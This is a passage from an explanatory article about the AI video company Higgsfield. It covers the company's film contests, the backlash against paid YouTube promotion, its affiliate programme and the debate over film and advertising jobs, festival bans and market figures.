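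The jury of Higgsfield's previous film contest, whose results the company publicised in March, also put storytelling and the director's intentions above technical polish, according to Advanced Television's *AI film contest data points to industry living alongside Hollywood* (2026). One juror, PJ Ace, the newsletter writer who had interviewed directors of the "Hell Grind" series, said Higgsfield's tools had "leveled the playing field" and let filmmakers concentrate on the story. If he is right, the advantage will shift from knowing how to write a long prompt to knowing how to tell a story as the tools improve.

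A fair test would compare entrants with similar experience, only some of whom had studied the "Hell Grind" files. Anyone could do a partial test by checking the finalists' public projects for the crew's methods, such as using separate assets for wet and injured characters or copying a floor plan from shot to shot. That would show whether good films use these methods, but not where the filmmakers learned them.

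The contest Higgsfield moved to its platform in October is probably more useful for a beginner. Entries to the Weekly Challenge must be exactly two minutes long, and each challenge concentrates on one technique. The first brief was to tell a story in a single continuous camera move. Free accounts can enter, and the top three films win between 10,000 and 30,000 credits. The company names the winners on a live stream a day after entries close, so students can compare their films with better ones while they still remember what went wrong. This doesn't replace a teacher's comments, but it gives students more feedback than ungraded homework does.

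### The paid YouTube videos

In August several well-known filmmakers on YouTube, including Matti Haapoja and Sam Kolder, posted videos that demonstrated Higgsfield and its new Seedance 2.5 model and presented the technology as the future of video production. Other creators responded by sharing what appeared to be screenshots of partnership offers from public relations firms working for Higgsfield, according to The Verge's report, excerpted in APH Networks' *Major YouTube creators are facing backlash for accepting AI money*. Fans concluded that the company was trying to buy public goodwill and turned against Haapoja almost immediately.

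The screenshots, if genuine, show that Higgsfield's representatives offered deals, but not what any particular filmmaker accepted or whether the company controlled what he said. Sponsorship is also normal on YouTube, where filmmakers advertise cameras and editing software.

The reaction was probably harsher this time because of the product. A camera sponsor wants viewers to film, whereas Higgsfield offers a way to avoid filming. People who follow a YouTuber to learn camera work could reasonably feel that he was being paid to tell them not to bother learning it.

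A demonstration normally shows only the clips that worked. If each took dozens of attempts, as in the opening of "Hell Grind", a viewer thinking of subscribing will underestimate the cost, even if every clip is real and the sponsor is named on screen. That viewer would learn more from the number of attempts behind each clip than from the usual sponsorship notice.

The dispute came six months after Mashrabov, responding to the complaints of February, had promised more discipline. It doesn't prove that he broke his promise, because paying filmmakers to demonstrate a product is very different from sending out stock footage as AI output. But the company still relied on paid promotion, and it soon made this easier. Under an affiliate programme with terms dated 24 August, anyone the company accepts can earn up to 25 per cent of the subscriptions bought through their link for up to a year, or at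 most about $147 per customer on the $49 plan. New customers who use a link get a discount of up to 50 per cent, but only for three hours, which leaves little time to look for an independent opinion.

In October Higgsfield ran a $50,000 contest for content starring Iman Gadzhi, one of its investors. Entrants had to make a film, advertisement or meme about his investment. Five of the ten prizes were for the posts that got the strongest response on Instagram.

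### The argument over jobs and access

Higgsfield recruited Catmull partly because his career suggests that generative AI could follow the path of computer animation, which looked like a threat to artists before Pixar turned it into a new kind of film. Mashrabov wrote that his company had admired how Pixar "brought artists and engineers together". Lang accepted that Catmull's presence lets Higgsfield connect the two revolutions, but doubted whether generative AI would be as good for the artists who make the films.

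Computer animation leaves more work for people than AI generation does. A computer-animated feature still needs hundreds of artists to design the characters, move them and light the scenes. "Hell Grind" had a crew of 15 and no actors, and at least four-fifths of its budget went on computing. On a conventional film, much of that money would have gone on wages.

#### What the workers object to

Film workers have reason to take the threat seriously, since Higgsfield claimed, in the post it later deleted, that its AI had replaced dozens of visual effects artists. In June the actors' union approved contract language on synthetic performers, but it binds only the producers who sign it. It does little about a film that a technology company makes in Almaty with no actors, or about 67,000 shorts made under rules that forbid human voices.

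Advertising is probably a more immediate concern than feature films. By August Higgsfield said it served 390 of the 500 largest American companies. Its Ad Multiplier tool takes a finished advertisement and generates versions with a different cast, product or location. An advertiser who wanted ten versions would once have paid actors and a crew for extra days of shooting. That work could disappear even if AI can't make a good feature film.

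Some of the resistance comes from festivals. The Manchester Animation Festival will ban films made with generative AI from its 2027 edition, according to Indie Shorts Mag's *Manchester Animation Festival Bans Generative AI Films for 2027* (2026). Sapporo Short Fest in Japan is instead offering an award for human creativity and craftsmanship among the films in its international competition, according to Indie Shorts Mag's *Sapporo Short Fest Launches ¥200,000 Human Intelligence Prize for Filmmakers* (2026).

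A festival can easily apply an AI ban to a film like "Hell Grind", in which a model generated every picture. It is harder to apply one to a hand-drawn film whose maker used AI to remove a scratch, because the festival has to decide which uses to ban and how to check for them. The Sapporo prize avoids some of this difficulty, because a jury can honour visible craft without checking what software every filmmaker used.

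AI films compete for much larger prizes, though. The Sapporo prize is worth well under $2,000. In October the Latvian filmmaker Nikolay Shestak won $450,000 for "The First Honest Day" at the first Astana AI Film Festival in Kazakhstan, which received more than 8,000 entries, according to Oslobođenje's *Latvijski autor osvojio 450.000 dolara na prvom Astana AI Film Festivalu* (2026). Euronews' *Latvian filmmaker wins AI film Grand Prix in Kazakhstan* (2026) gives the prize as €400,000, roughly the same amount. An animator who refuses to use AI on principle gives up a chance at sums that short films almost never earn.

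#### What the supporters answer

Supporters talk less about existing jobs than about people who never had one. The model Natalia Vodianova Arnault, who invested in Higgsfield in August and advises it, described "a young person with an extraordinary eye and no budget". Entries from 176 countries suggest that many such people exist, or at least that many want to find out whether they have that talent.

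Access to the tools does not guarantee a career, however. The contest awarded 14 prizes for 67,223 entries, or about one for every 4,800 films. By March Higgsfield had given out $750,000 in earlier contests and more than $1 million through Higgsfield Earn, according to XPR Media's *The Largest AI Film Competition Highlights Emerging Trends in Global AI Filmmaking*. Those sums matter to the people who received them, but they come from a marketing budget, and a filmmaker needs an audience or a client who will keep paying after the promotion ends.

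The other answer, from a headline in Advanced Television, is that AI film will grow alongside Hollywood, not replace it. To support its optimism, the article cites a rise in sales of AI video generators from $717 million to $946 million in 2026, and $4.7 billion of venture capital for AI video startups in 2025. BroadwayWorld's *AI Film Contest Data Points to Where the Future of Cinema* (2026) gives the same sales figures. Both articles appeared in March, so the 2026 total must have been a forecast. It also looks too low, because in August Higgsfield put its own annualised revenue at $700 million.

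These figures measure what customers and investors spend on the software, and they would rise whether it helped filmmakers find work or put them out of it. It would be more useful to compare days worked and rates paid, for editors and effects artists as well as actors, before and after their employers adopted these tools.

There are some new jobs. Higgsfield offers its largest customers a "Forward Deployed Creative", who helps their marketing teams learn the platform, and PJ Ace runs a company that makes AI advertisements. An effects artist with good visual judgment might do well in either role. But a sound recordist or a stunt performer has few skills that apply to this work, even after a free course in writing prompts.
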